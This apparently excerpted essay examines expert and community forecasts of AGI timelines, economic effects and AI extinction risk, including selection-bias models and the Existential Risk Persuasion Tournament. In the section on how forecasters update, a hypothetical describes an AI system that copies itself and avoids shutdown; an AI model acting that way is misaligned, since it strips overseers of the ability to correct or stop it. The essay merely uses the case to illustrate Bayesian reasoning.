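Experts differed from one another by much more. A quarter of them gave at least an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of hard mathematical problems, while another quarter gave 30% or less. Whether a panellist is an economist or a computer scientist is a poor predictor of which of these quarters they belong to.

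### When the panel expects AGI

In the spring of 2026 FRI asked LEAP's panellists about AGI, using a demanding definition. The system must be commercially available and meet two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile (judged by 2025 performance) on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

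Panellists first estimated the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists. They then estimated the year this would happen, assuming it does. The Forecasting Research Institute reports a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

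The 2050 date is therefore later than it looks, because it leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Write *G(t)* for the probability that AGI has arrived by year *t* if it arrives before 2100. The overall probability is then

*F(t)* = 0.8 × *G(t)*.

This gives 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. *F* reaches 50% when *G* is 62.5%, halfway between the experts' 2050 and 2065 answers, which is in about 2057. The calculation combines medians from separate questions, so it may not match any individual expert's forecast. Still, comparing the conditional 2050 median with an unconditional median from another source makes the experts' forecast look about seven years earlier than it is.

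The definition also pushes the forecast date later. A system that beat most professionals in almost every office job but failed in one occupation would not qualify, and a system that met the standard would not count until most panellists agreed that it had. LEAP's definition is less demanding in that it does not require robots, whereas HLMI in the AI Impacts surveys covers every task. Yet the academic AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave 2047 for HLMI, while LEAP's experts in 2026 gave 2050 for AGI. This gap probably reflects the different questions rather than growing scepticism among experts. The AI Impacts respondents estimated when HLMI would be feasible, while LEAP's panellists had to predict when a product would be on sale and when their colleagues would recognise it as AGI.

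FRI also asked how AI would affect society, using a scale by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by importance. Level 8 is a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 is a "technology of the millennium", such as the Industrial Revolution. On average, experts gave a 24% chance that AI would reach level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance that it would reach level 10, which FRI compares to the rise of humans. Superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. Both groups saw about a one-in-three chance of change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution by 2040, even though their median date for AGI was around the middle of the century.

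### What the 23% for rapid progress means

FRI stated in its first report on LEAP that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. In this scenario, AI writes Pulitzer-worthy novels, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. The estimate was newsworthy because it came from a broad panel rather than a forum or company.

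Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, objected that respondents had to choose among three scenarios (slow, moderate and rapid). Choosing "rapid" therefore meant only that a respondent expected it to be the closest match, even if much of what it describes did not happen. Similarly, someone who expected almost no progress would still have had to choose "slow".

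Critics then noticed a second problem. FRI had asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each scenario in December 2030, so the answers were predicted vote shares rather than probabilities. For example, a forecaster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose each panellist answers with the average share of the panel that they expect to choose "rapid". Someone certain that the share will be 23% answers 23% and sees no chance that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". Another panellist sees a 46% chance that exactly half will choose it and a 54% chance that nobody will. This panellist also answers 23%, because 0.46 × 50% = 23%. An answer of 23% is therefore consistent with any probability from 0 to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". It would be an ordinary probability only if everyone on the panel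 were going to vote the same way.

FRI accepted the criticism and had corrected its report and announcement by late November 2025. According to the corrected sentence, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the world most closely resembles the rapid scenario. Researchers can still compare vote-share answers between groups if everyone read the question the same way, but they can't compare those answers with a probability from a community poll or a prediction site.

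### Forecasts of economic effects

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey separated how capable AI will become from what capable AI would do to the economy, two questions that people often conflate. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast growth, employment and inequality in each scenario.

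The final sample contained 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary, also titled *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, describes the economists as "leading", which slightly overstates their standing. Only two came from the pool of well-known economists, and 63% had never published in one of the discipline's top five journals. The researchers contacted 4,866 experts, and about 3% finished the survey, which took eight hours on average. Economists willing to spend that long on AI forecasts are probably more interested in AI than their colleagues. The researchers weighted the economists' answers by experience and continent, but this doesn't correct for the difference in interest.

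In most of their analyses, Karger and colleagues group the company employees and policy researchers together as "AI experts". The table shows average probabilities of rapid progress and median growth forecasts. The brackets contain the range covering the middle half of each group.

| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 | Annual GDP growth in 2045–2049 if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 14.0% (6.7–20%) | 3.5% (3.0–4.5%) |
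| AI company employees and policy researchers | 16.1% (5–20%) | 5.3% (3.1–10.0%) |
| Superforecasters | 12.6% (5–15%) | 4.0% (2.6–5.0%) |
| Public | 18.1% (5–25%) | 4.5% (3.1–7.0%) |

The groups gave rapid progress similar average probabilities. The highest and lowest averages are 5.5 points apart, while the middle half of forecasts from AI company employees and policy researchers alone spans 15 points. The public gave rapid progress the highest average probability, even though LEAP's public sample usually predicted less progress than experts, including on self-driving cars and drug discovery.

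The groups differ more in the growth column. Assuming the same rapid progress, the median AI company employee or policy researcher expected growth of 5.3% a year, and the median economist expected 3.5%. A quarter of the first group expected 10% or more, while the cutoff for the top quarter of economists was less than half that. LEAP's panellists showed a similar gap when they answered a shortened version of the survey in February 2026. The median forecast was 6% among industry and policy experts, 5.5% among computer scientists and 4% among economists.

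This qualifies LEAP's finding that the kind of expert makes no difference. The groups may differ little about what AI will be able to do, and more about how highly capable AI would affect the economy. Economists justified their modest forecasts by citing ageing populations, shortages of energy and chips, slow adoption, and the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity. They also saw charts of past growth while answering, and Karger and colleagues concede that respondents may have stayed too close to those numbers.

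### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic impact mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by dividing the variance in economists' forecasts into parts. Two parts measure disagreement between economists, one about how likely rapid progress is and the other about what will happen within a given scenario. The remaining parts measure how uncertain each economist is.

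In economists' forecasts of GDP growth in 2030, disagreement about the likelihood of rapid progress accounted for 0.3% of the variance, and disagreement about growth within a scenario accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. The gap between the two kinds of disagreement was wider when AI company employees and policy researchers forecast the share of adults who will be in the labour force in 2050. There, they accounted for 0.7% and 61.7% of the variance.

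The 0.3% needs careful reading, because the method almost guarantees a low number. If *p* is an economist's probability of rapid progress, and *D* is the difference in average growth between rapid progress and the other scenarios, then

contribution of disagreement about capabilities = variance of *p* × *D*².

In these data *D* was only about one percentage point, because the economists didn't expect even rapid progress to raise growth much by 2030. Given their 14% average, they would have disagreed most sharply about capabilities if 14% of them had been certain of rapid progress and the rest certain that it wouldn't happen. The variance of *p* would then have been 0.14 × 0.86, or about 0.12, and the contribution would have risen to about 5% of the total, still less than a third of the 16.1%.

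The economists could therefore have produced this result even if they disagreed deeply about capabilities, and on some measures they did. A quarter gave slow progress a probability below 17%, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. The method also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of those two is likelier as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues also mention that two people may imagine different AI systems when they read the same scenario, though the written explanations suggested to them that this effect was small.

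Convincing the typical economist in this sample that AI will surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030 would not by itself lead that economist to share enthusiasts' view of the economy. The two sides would still disagree about adoption, investment and bottlenecks. Many of these economists could apparently shorten their AGI timelines and still not expect fast transformative change.

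### How wording changes the AI Impacts results

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys of academic AI researchers. In each of the rounds below, it randomly assigned respondents to answer a question about either HLMI (every task) or the full automation of labour (every occupation). The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 50% probability.

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
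|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the groups were similar and the questions themselves must account for nearly all of the difference in their answers. The order of the forecasts is also strange, since machines that can do every task should already be able to do every occupation.

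Several differences between the questions may have contributed. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Researchers in the other group first considered four specific occupations, and may then have thought of jobs that are hard to automate, such as surgery. Respondents may have taken "task" to mean something narrow and well specified, whereas an occupation includes vague responsibilities and physical work. Some may also have pictured companies actually replacing their staff, although both questions were explicitly about feasibility alone. The different meanings of "task" and "occupation" seem the most plausible main cause, but nobody has shown this.

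The format of the question also affected researchers' forecasts. AI Impacts asked some researchers for the year when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be 50% likely and others for its probability in 10, 20 or 50 years. The second group's answers implied dates about 20 years later. Researchers with settled views would give the same forecast in either format, so many of these answers were probably made up on the spot.

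Groups differ by less than this when they answer the same question. AGI conference attendees and top AI authors were 10 years apart in Müller and Bostrom's survey. LEAP's experts and superforecasters are three years apart on AGI. Even on the question about eight-hour software tasks, where the public was far more cautious than any other group, the widest gap was nine years. Someone comparing two surveys that define AI differently can easily mistake an effect of wording for a difference between communities.

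Differences in wording can't explain the gaps between groups in a single survey, though. All four groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey read the same definition, and the AGI conference attendees still gave the earliest median forecast.

### Where the enthusiasts are

An enthusiast who joins LEAP appears in the data as a computer scientist, an engineer, an economist or a policy researcher. The policy group probably contains the most people with ties to the older communities. The organisations represented on the panel include GovAI, which grew out of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which began inside Rethink Priorities, a research group in the effective altruism movement. If people with these ties made up a large part of the policy group and gave much earlier dates than everyone else, the group's forecasts should have differed from those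 of the other groups. FRI found no systematic difference, but this is weak evidence because the policy group also includes many people from think tanks with no such ties.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues' 2018 survey allows a rough comparison between enthusiasts and LEAP's experts. Attendees at the enthusiasts' conference in Prague gave a median of 15 years until AI could do 90% of the tasks that people do for pay, or about 2033. Eight years later, LEAP's experts gave 2050 for a somewhat similar standard. Enthusiasm can't explain the whole 17-year gap, because the full 2018 sample, drawn mostly from mainstream AI conferences, gave 25 years, or about 2043. That is still about seven years before LEAP's date, and this difference is more likely to reflect LEAP's stricter definition, its condition about 2100 and its different mix of experts.

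Polls on LessWrong, the Effective Altruism Forum and r/singularity are even harder to compare with LEAP, because some of their questions leave members to define the terms. Given the AI Impacts results, a gap of 10 or 20 years between a forum poll and an expert panel is weak evidence that the two groups disagree. Forum members may well expect AI sooner, and a poll using LEAP's questions, which FRI publishes, could test this. The poll would also need to record how long each person had been a member and how many people saw the question without answering it.

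LEAP's respondents may increasingly be people who find AI interesting. The panel started with 339 experts and about 1,400 members of the public, but only 231 experts and 706 members of the public answered in February 2026. If people who lost interest in the monthly questions tended to expect less from AI, the remaining panel would expect more from it on average, even if nobody had changed their mind.

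### Company leaders and their field

The most striking difference is between the heads of AI companies and almost everyone else. In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI systems would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second presidential term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI put the probability at about 100% that AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, saying in August 2025 that something one could reasonably call AGI might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five.

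Assuming AGI arrives this century, LEAP's experts gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2039. Even Hassabis's range, 2030 to 2035, ends before then. The leaders did not use LEAP's definition of AGI, and a looser one could explain several years of the difference, but it seems less likely to explain all of it.

Economic predictions are easier to compare because their terms are clearer. Amodei suggested in May 2025 that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The median economist surveyed by Karger and colleagues forecast 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. AI company employees and policy researchers forecast about 7% in the rapid case. Hassabis expects a transformation ten times bigger than the Industrial Revolution and perhaps ten times faster. The same employees and researchers expected rapid progress to bring economic growth of around 5% a year by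 mid-century.

Other contrasts are weaker than they appear. The Forecasting Research Institute compares its question about tiny companies with Altman's prediction that ten-person companies worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon". LEAP's median expert gave 2032, but the question was about three companies, each worth $10 billion with at most five employees, so Altman and the median expert could both be right.

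Some of the gap between company leaders and expert panels must come from comparing individuals with medians. A median doesn't show the views of a panel's most bullish members, and journalists quote company leaders partly because their predictions are dramatic. Leaders also need to raise money, and people who doubted that AGI was near would have had less reason to found a company to build it. Leaders may know things that outsiders don't, but their staff would know many of the same things, and LEAP's industry respondents did not stand out from its other experts. Only 20 of those 76 industry respondents worked at the five leading companies, too few to show what employees there believe. Still, the leaders' predictions are well outside the panel's normal range. In February 2026, three-quarters of LEAP's industry and policy experts gave the rapid scenario a 30% chance or less.

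## How selection into a group can bias its shared forecast

Someone who thinks AGI is a century away has little reason to start a company to build it or spend evenings on a forum about it. People who do these things will therefore tend to expect AGI sooner than others, even if they know no more and reason just as well. The size of this effect depends on how much informed people disagree and how strongly their forecasts influence their decision to join.

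### Who joins

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats a person's timeline as the result of knowledge about AI and of other, fairly independent factors, such as general optimism. A simple way to write this is

*X* = *K* + *T*,

where *X* is the number of years a person expects to wait for AGI, *K* is the wait that the evidence supports, and *T* is the number of years that the person's temperament adds or subtracts. If people are equally well informed, *K* is the same for everyone. If *T* also averages zero, the population's average forecast equals *K*.

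Suppose *K* is 40 years and *T* follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 12 years. Only people who expect AGI in less than 34 years join the community, which is 31% of the population. Their forecasts follow what statisticians call a truncated normal distribution, and its mean is

mean = μ − σ × φ(α)/Φ(α), with α = (*c* − μ)/σ.

Here μ is the population's mean (40), σ is its standard deviation (12) and *c* is the cutoff (34). φ(α) is the height of the standard bell curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of the curve's area to the left of α. In this example α is −0.5, φ(α) is 0.352 and Φ(α) is 0.309, so the members' mean is 40 − 12 × 1.14, or about 26 years.

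The community's average is 14 years too early, although nobody reasoned badly. AI Impacts points out that even when forecasters' errors average out across the population, a field can be biased if only the optimists enter it. The cutoff also reduces the standard deviation of members' forecasts from 12 years to about 6, so they seem to agree unusually well. People who stay out forecast 46 years on average, so a survey of both groups would find a gap of about 20 years.

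No real community has such a sharp cutoff. People also join because of friends, jobs or free time. If the correlation between expecting AGI early and being inclined to join is 0.5, and the same share of people joins, the bias halves to about 7 years. The bias is also proportional to σ, so selection should matter little on questions where informed people mostly agree. This fits Gruetzemacher and colleagues' finding that attendees of enthusiast and mainstream conferences made similar forecasts for the coming decade but different ones for more extreme automation.

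Economists have described the same mechanism in other settings. Van den Steen (2004), in *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, considers rational people who start with different beliefs and choose the action they think most likely to succeed. They are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overestimated than one they have underestimated. *The Quality of Expertise* applies this to research. People study a question because they believe the work will be fruitful, so those who do will be too optimistic about their work even if people's beliefs are correct on average.

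A member who understood this selection effect could correct for it by assuming their own forecast is probably too early, but people don't seem to make this kind of correction. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware that people tend to choose what they overestimate, and ended up overoptimistic about their choices.

### Who leaves, speaks and defers

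Members who come to doubt that AGI is near may leave, which can hide how much individuals have changed their minds. Suppose discouraging news makes everyone in the example expect AGI six years later, so that *K* rises from 40 to 46, and anyone whose forecast is now 34 years or more leaves. Membership falls by almost half, and the average forecast among those who remain is about 28 years. That average has moved by less than 2 years, although every individual's forecast moved by 6. An outsider who tracked only the average might conclude that the community ignores evidence. A researcher would have to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to find out whether it does.

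More confident members may also speak more. If the half of the community with the earliest forecasts writes three times as many posts as the other half, the average forecast across posts is about 24 years away, compared with 26 across members. This effect is small, in line with AI Impacts' estimate that selective publication makes forecasts in public statements less than a decade earlier than those in surveys.

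Experts who volunteer predictions may differ from experts in general. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a post written on behalf of Kaj Sotala, offers a 1973 poll as a single data point for this idea. Michie asked 63 people working in or around AI, a less self-selected group, when machines would reach adult human level. One chose 10 years, 16 chose 20 years, 20 chose 50 years and 26 chose more than 50. Nearly three-quarters gave at least 50 years, while AI researchers' published predictions from that time were often much earlier.

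Members may also defer to one another, as many in these communities say they do. Deference doesn't necessarily make forecasts earlier, but it makes a large group less informative than it looks. If *n* people's errors each have variance σ², and the correlation between any two people's errors is *r*, the variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*.

The average of *m* independent people would have variance σ²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

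*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With 100 members and a correlation of 0.3, *m* is 100/30.7, or about 3. If σ is 12 years, the typical error of the group's average is 6.6 years, whereas with 100 independent people it would be 1.2 years. Recruiting more members barely helps, because ten members are equivalent to 2.7 independent ones and *m* can never exceed 1/*r*, which is 3.3 here.

*Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) derives limits of this kind for sources whose errors are jointly normal and finds them "remarkably low". The 0.3 in the example is only an illustration. Errors can also be correlated without any deference, for example if people read the same papers, so the formula also applies to academics and superforecasters. People can reduce the correlation by saying what they would think if they ignored everyone else's opinion.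 In a footnote to *Broad Timelines*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, a forecaster describes leaning towards such a view when stating probabilities, to avoid "deference cascades".

### AI Impacts' estimate of the bias

AI Impacts used the early collection of public predictions to estimate how large the selection bias might be. People who are optimistic about AI are more likely to enter the field, and those who think human-level AI is feasible soon are more likely to specialise in AGI. Selection should therefore bias AI researchers' forecasts towards earlier dates, and AGI researchers' forecasts even more so. The median predictions follow this order, with about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more decades between AI researchers and people outside the field.

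AI Impacts adds that selection biases forecasts only to the extent that they depend on personal judgment rather than an explicit procedure that others can check. It also says that selection biases an overall average only if some groups supply more than their share of predictions. In the example above, sampling members and non-members in proportion to their numbers would give the correct average of 40 years, while taking 80% of the predictions from members would give 30. The surveys AI Impacts had recorded were lopsided in this way, with 80% targeting AI or AGI researchers and about half of those targeting AGI researchers in particular.

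AI Impacts argues that the selection bias is probably no larger than the gap between the groups' forecasts, because several other factors, such as wishful thinking, could also lead AGI researchers to predict earlier dates, while few obvious factors would lead them to predict later ones.

This reasoning fails if AGI researchers' knowledge makes their forecasts later. People who work on general AI every day may know about obstacles that others have missed. If selection makes the group's dates 30 years earlier and knowledge of the obstacles makes them 10 years later, the observed gap is 20 years, which is 10 years less than the selection bias. AI Impacts briefly acknowledges that expertise could push forecasts either way, so the observed gap is not a reliable upper bound on the bias.

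A related question is how much of the gap is the selected group's error. AI Impacts says that the people left behind should be somewhat too pessimistic, but that most of the bias belongs to the selected group because it is much smaller. The model supports this. If selection is the only cause of the gap and a share *p* of the population joins, then

members' bias = (1 − *p*) × gap.

When 31% join, the members' average is 14 years below the unbiased average and the non-members' is 6 years above it, a gap of 20 years. If the cutoff were 46 years, 69% would join, and the averages would be 34 years for members and 54 for non-members. The gap would still be 20 years, but the non-members' average would now be the one 14 years from the unbiased average. AGI researchers were a small minority when AI Impacts made its argument. Now that the largest AI companies say they are building AGI, it is less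 safe to assume that people outside the group are close to the unbiased average.

AI Impacts' conclusions are also firmer than the argument supports. Its *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) no longer treats the two-decade gap as a maximum, and gives "around two decades" as the expected effect of using populations selected for optimism. The argument shows that a bias of this size is possible, but it is equally compatible with a bias of five years and a large contribution from something else.

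### Rival explanations

AGI researchers might expect AGI sooner than others do because they have better information. They might also be subject to wishful thinking or the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own projects will take. Better information would be a reason to give their forecasts more weight than other people's, while either bias would be a reason to adjust them.

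Grace asked whether the distributions of predicted dates could distinguish between some of these explanations. The planning fallacy might shorten every predicted wait by the same fraction. Selection would leave only the early part of the other AI researchers' distribution, or give that part extra weight. Better information might narrow the range of forecasts, or exclude dates that everyone with inside knowledge rejects. She found that all of these patterns roughly fitted the data.

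The table shows how three explanations would change a group's forecasts, and why they are so hard to tell apart. It starts from the same population as before, with a mean of 40 years and a standard deviation of 12. The better-information case uses an assumed bell curve with a mean of 26 years and a standard deviation of 6.

| Explanation | Earliest 10% of members expect AGI within | Earliest 50% | Earliest 90% |
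|---|---|---|---|
| Only people who expect AGI within 34 years join | 18 years | 28 years | 33 years |
| Members cut every wait by a third | 16 years | 27 years | 37 years |
| Members know more, and their forecasts cluster | 18 years | 26 years | 34 years |

The share of members who expect AGI by a given year differs by at most about 18 percentage points between these explanations. With forecasts from only 13 AGI researchers, a standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would need a discrepancy of about 36 points to rule one of them out. The clearest sign of selection in the table is the abrupt end at 34 years, and even this would disappear if people joined for a mixture of reasons. AI Impacts supports its view by noting that the observed distributions match those that selection would produce, but this is weak evidence when the rival explanations fit too.

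Forecasts that people made before joining would be better evidence. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* used similar logic to separate selection from motivated reasoning, in which people convince themselves that what they chose is good. Under selection, people should overestimate an option even before they choose it. To test for the planning fallacy, researchers could ask AGI developers about both their own project and a rival's, since the fallacy should mainly shorten forecasts for their own.

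Grace suggests that people close to the work might see that AGI is near before others do, and that this information would then take time to spread. As this explanation would predict, the date that academic AI researchers gave for HLMI moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But AI products also improved visibly in that period, so researchers could have changed their minds without learning anything from AGI specialists.

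Wishful thinking is harder to test. Mayraz (2011) models people whose beliefs depend partly on what they want to be true. If AGI researchers' hopes determined their forecasts, they should have been optimistic about AGI's outcome as well as its arrival date. Yet in Müller and Bostrom's survey, the AGI conference attendees were more pessimistic about the outcome than the most-cited AI authors. This counts against simple wishful thinking, but Mayraz's model also allows for unrealistic pessimism, so it could fit either result.

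### Why experts' dates may be too late

The same process can make mainstream fields too sceptical. Researchers who come to believe that AGI is near may leave universities for companies trying to build it, while those who think AGI is a distraction can stay and work on something else. A survey of those who remain would then produce late dates for AGI, even if none of them had special reasons for doubt.

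Professional caution could also make experts' stated dates later. An academic who publicly predicts AGI within ten years risks looking foolish, but hardly anyone will remember a wrong prediction about 2090. *Accuracy of AI Predictions* notes that one person may "predict" the year when AI becomes more likely than not, while another gives the year when it seems almost certain. The 50% and 90% years from the most-cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey were 20 years apart, so two people who both held these views could publicly predict dates 20 years apart. Anonymous surveys that specify the probability avoid most of this problem.

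Some research links knowledge with caution. *Real knowledge is to know the extent of one's ignorance* (2025), a working paper, says that people with more knowledge or experience are often more careful about how much they trust their own assessments. In *Financial Professionals' Overconfidence*, Menkhoff compared financial forecasters' ratings of their own performance with their actual performance and found less overconfidence among those with more working experience. Both findings are about how reliable people think they are, not how soon they expect a technology to arrive. A forecaster who becomes less certain should give more probability to both very early and very late dates. Caution therefore makes experts' forecasts later only if they express it by choosing a later date as the safer guess.

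AI researchers' near-term forecasts show no strong bias toward early or late dates. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked forecasts of AI milestones that researchers made in 2016 and found that six were too early and six too late. Temperament can influence distant forecasts much more, so these results don't rule out a bias in the same researchers' forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive.

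### Technology forecasts in Austria and Germany

Technology forecasts outside AI offer a test of whether people who are more involved in a field are more optimistic about it. *Over-optimism Among Experts in Assessment and Foresight* (Tichy, 2002) used two national Delphi surveys, one from Germany in 1993 and one from Austria in 1998. In a Delphi survey, organisers question participants in several rounds and show them the group's earlier answers before they respond again. The Austrian exercise had about 250 experts on its panels and about 3,200 respondents to its surveys, according to *Review and Analysis of National Foresight* (2003).

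*The decision Delphi as a tool of technology policy* (Tichy, 2001) describes an Austrian government exercise that looked for market niches the country might dominate within 15 years, rather than only asking when technologies would arrive. The exercise relied on people who were helping to develop the relevant technologies, so many participants had a personal interest in the answers.

Participants also rated their own expertise. Tichy considers this an appropriate way to identify experts, but found that optimism rose with self-rated knowledge. Among people who gave themselves the top rating, those in business had a stronger optimism bias than those in academia or public administration. They were most optimistic about whether an innovation would be realised, how innovative it was and whether their country could lead in exploiting it. Tichy attributes the top experts' optimism to their involvement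 and to underestimating how hard it is to put innovations into practice and get people to adopt them. He recommends that panels include both specialists and less specialised experts, drawn from different kinds of organisation.

Only four of the Austrian exercise's 15 years had passed by 2002, so the outcomes couldn't yet show whether the top experts were biased towards optimism or knew something that others didn't. Another of Tichy's results makes superior knowledge a less likely explanation. The optimism was more pronounced for organisational innovations and for the least pioneering ones, whereas inside technical knowledge should help specialists most with pioneering technologies.

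Tichy's study is reasonable evidence that involvement and optimism go together, but it can't show which comes first. Working on a technology may make people optimistic, or optimists may choose to work on it. The business result also doesn't fully apply to AI, since industry respondents on the LEAP panel did not stand out from its other experts. LEAP's questions are mostly about the world, while the Austrian participants judged the prospects of their own country and often their own industry.

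### How to use a selected group's forecasts

Selection makes agreement within a group weaker evidence. In the example, the community's average forecast for AGI is 26 years if the evidence supports a wait of 40 years, and 28 if it supports 46, so knowing the average helps very little in telling which is true. The number of members is more informative, because twice as many people join in the first case as in the second. But real membership also depends on publicity and how easy it is to join, so the growth of a forum like r/singularity is a poor substitute for a survey of the wider population.

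Adding 14 years to every enthusiast's forecast would be the wrong way to correct for this bias. The 14-year figure depends on how much informed people disagree, what share of them join, and how closely joining depends on their forecasts, and nobody has measured these for the communities in question. The correction would also discard any better information members have. AI Impacts says that any part of the gap not due to bias points to information worth investigating, which means asking the group for its reasons.

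Other fields also depend on advice from people with a stake in the answer. Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* describes grant reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health, who know the most about research close to their own but are also most likely to be biased about it. Guerrero (2021), in *The Interested Expert Problem and the Epistemology of Juries*, asks when people can rationally rely on experts with a stake in the matter. For AI timelines, it helps that outsiders can check some of what these experts offer without trusting them.

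The quality of an argument about how quickly computing power will grow depends on its premises, not on who makes it. But selection affects which arguments people produce, because a community that expects AGI soon will spend more effort on reasons for early dates than on reasons for late ones. A reader would therefore be misled by counting the arguments on each side instead of examining each one. Forecasts from enthusiasts and academics can be scored in the same way if they have a clear date and a clear rule for deciding whether they came true. The scorer has to include everyone who made a forecast, because choosing forecasters after the results are known selects for luck.

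## How forecasters change their minds when shown arguments and new results

Two people can weigh a new result identically and still disagree about AI afterwards, like the academic and the forum regular in the earlier example, who started at 10% and 50% and both tripled their odds. Taking the logarithm of Bayes' rule shows why the gap persists:

log(odds after) = log(odds before) + log(likelihood ratio).

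Each result adds the same amount to both people's log odds, so the gap between them stays the same on that scale. Their probabilities get close only after a lot of evidence. Five such results in a row would take them to 96% and 99.6%.

The same result can move two people's log odds by different amounts without either of them being biased, because a likelihood ratio depends on a person's other beliefs. Suppose testers announce that an AI system can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Two forecasters agree that this announcement has a 50% probability if AI is heading for catastrophe, 50% if AI becomes powerful but stays under control, and 1% if AI stays weak. One of them thinks that, without a catastrophe, powerful AI and weak AI are equally likely. For her the announcement has a 25.5% probability if no catastrophe is coming, so the likelihood ratio is 0.5/0.255, and the news roughly doubles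 her odds of catastrophe. The other thinks weak AI is 98% likely if there is no catastrophe, so the same news multiplies his odds by about 25.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters tried to persuade one another about threats to humanity. According to its report, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, they made individual forecasts and held team discussions, and each team wrote a summary of its members' arguments.

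The Forecasting Research Institute couldn't pay people for accurate forecasts about 2100. Its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes bonuses for participants who wrote persuasive explanations and also accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind the design was that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill would together produce agreement.

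Experts and superforecasters disagreed in most risk categories, and they disagreed most about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports their final median forecasts. AI experts gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and superforecasters gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, AI experts gave 12% and superforecasters gave 2.13%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants.

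The groups also finished with different timelines. In a post written with FRI, Rose Hadshar reports that the median superforecaster expected an advanced AI system in 2060 and the median expert in 2046. The system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against determined questioners, among other requirements. About two dozen experts answered this question, and only nine of them were AI specialists.

With such small numbers, the experts who answered a given question in the tournament may not have been representative. One question was whether the world economy would ever grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100. Ten experts answered it both in the tournament and in a later survey, and their median forecast in the tournament was a 16.9% chance. The median among all 58 experts who answered it in the survey was 10%. Superforecasters gave about 3% both times, so the gap between the groups halved.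 The experts who forecast this question in the tournament may have been unusually bullish, though the survey's later date and lack of payment could also have affected the answers.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to a reader of the announcement who quotes the tournament report. The two groups therefore differed in their ties to an enthusiast community as well as in expertise.

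### Why few people changed their minds

In theory, the lack of convergence is surprising. The mathematician Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian reasoners who start from the same prior must agree once their opinions are common knowledge. Real people start from different priors, and they may also reason badly. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely on distant questions, where their forecasts would not soon be checked.

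In support, they observe that people who strongly believed in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. The long-run pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks the danger begins only when AI surpasses people has no reason to make unusual forecasts about the next two years. The pattern also doesn't show that either group was generally worse at forecasting, because the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports nearly identical accuracy on short-run questions.

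A community can leave its members with a poor idea of what outsiders need to hear, even if its arguments are good. Rosenberg and colleagues quote Peter McCluskey, a participant who had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI advances were hype. He was unprepared to explain to them why he disagreed.

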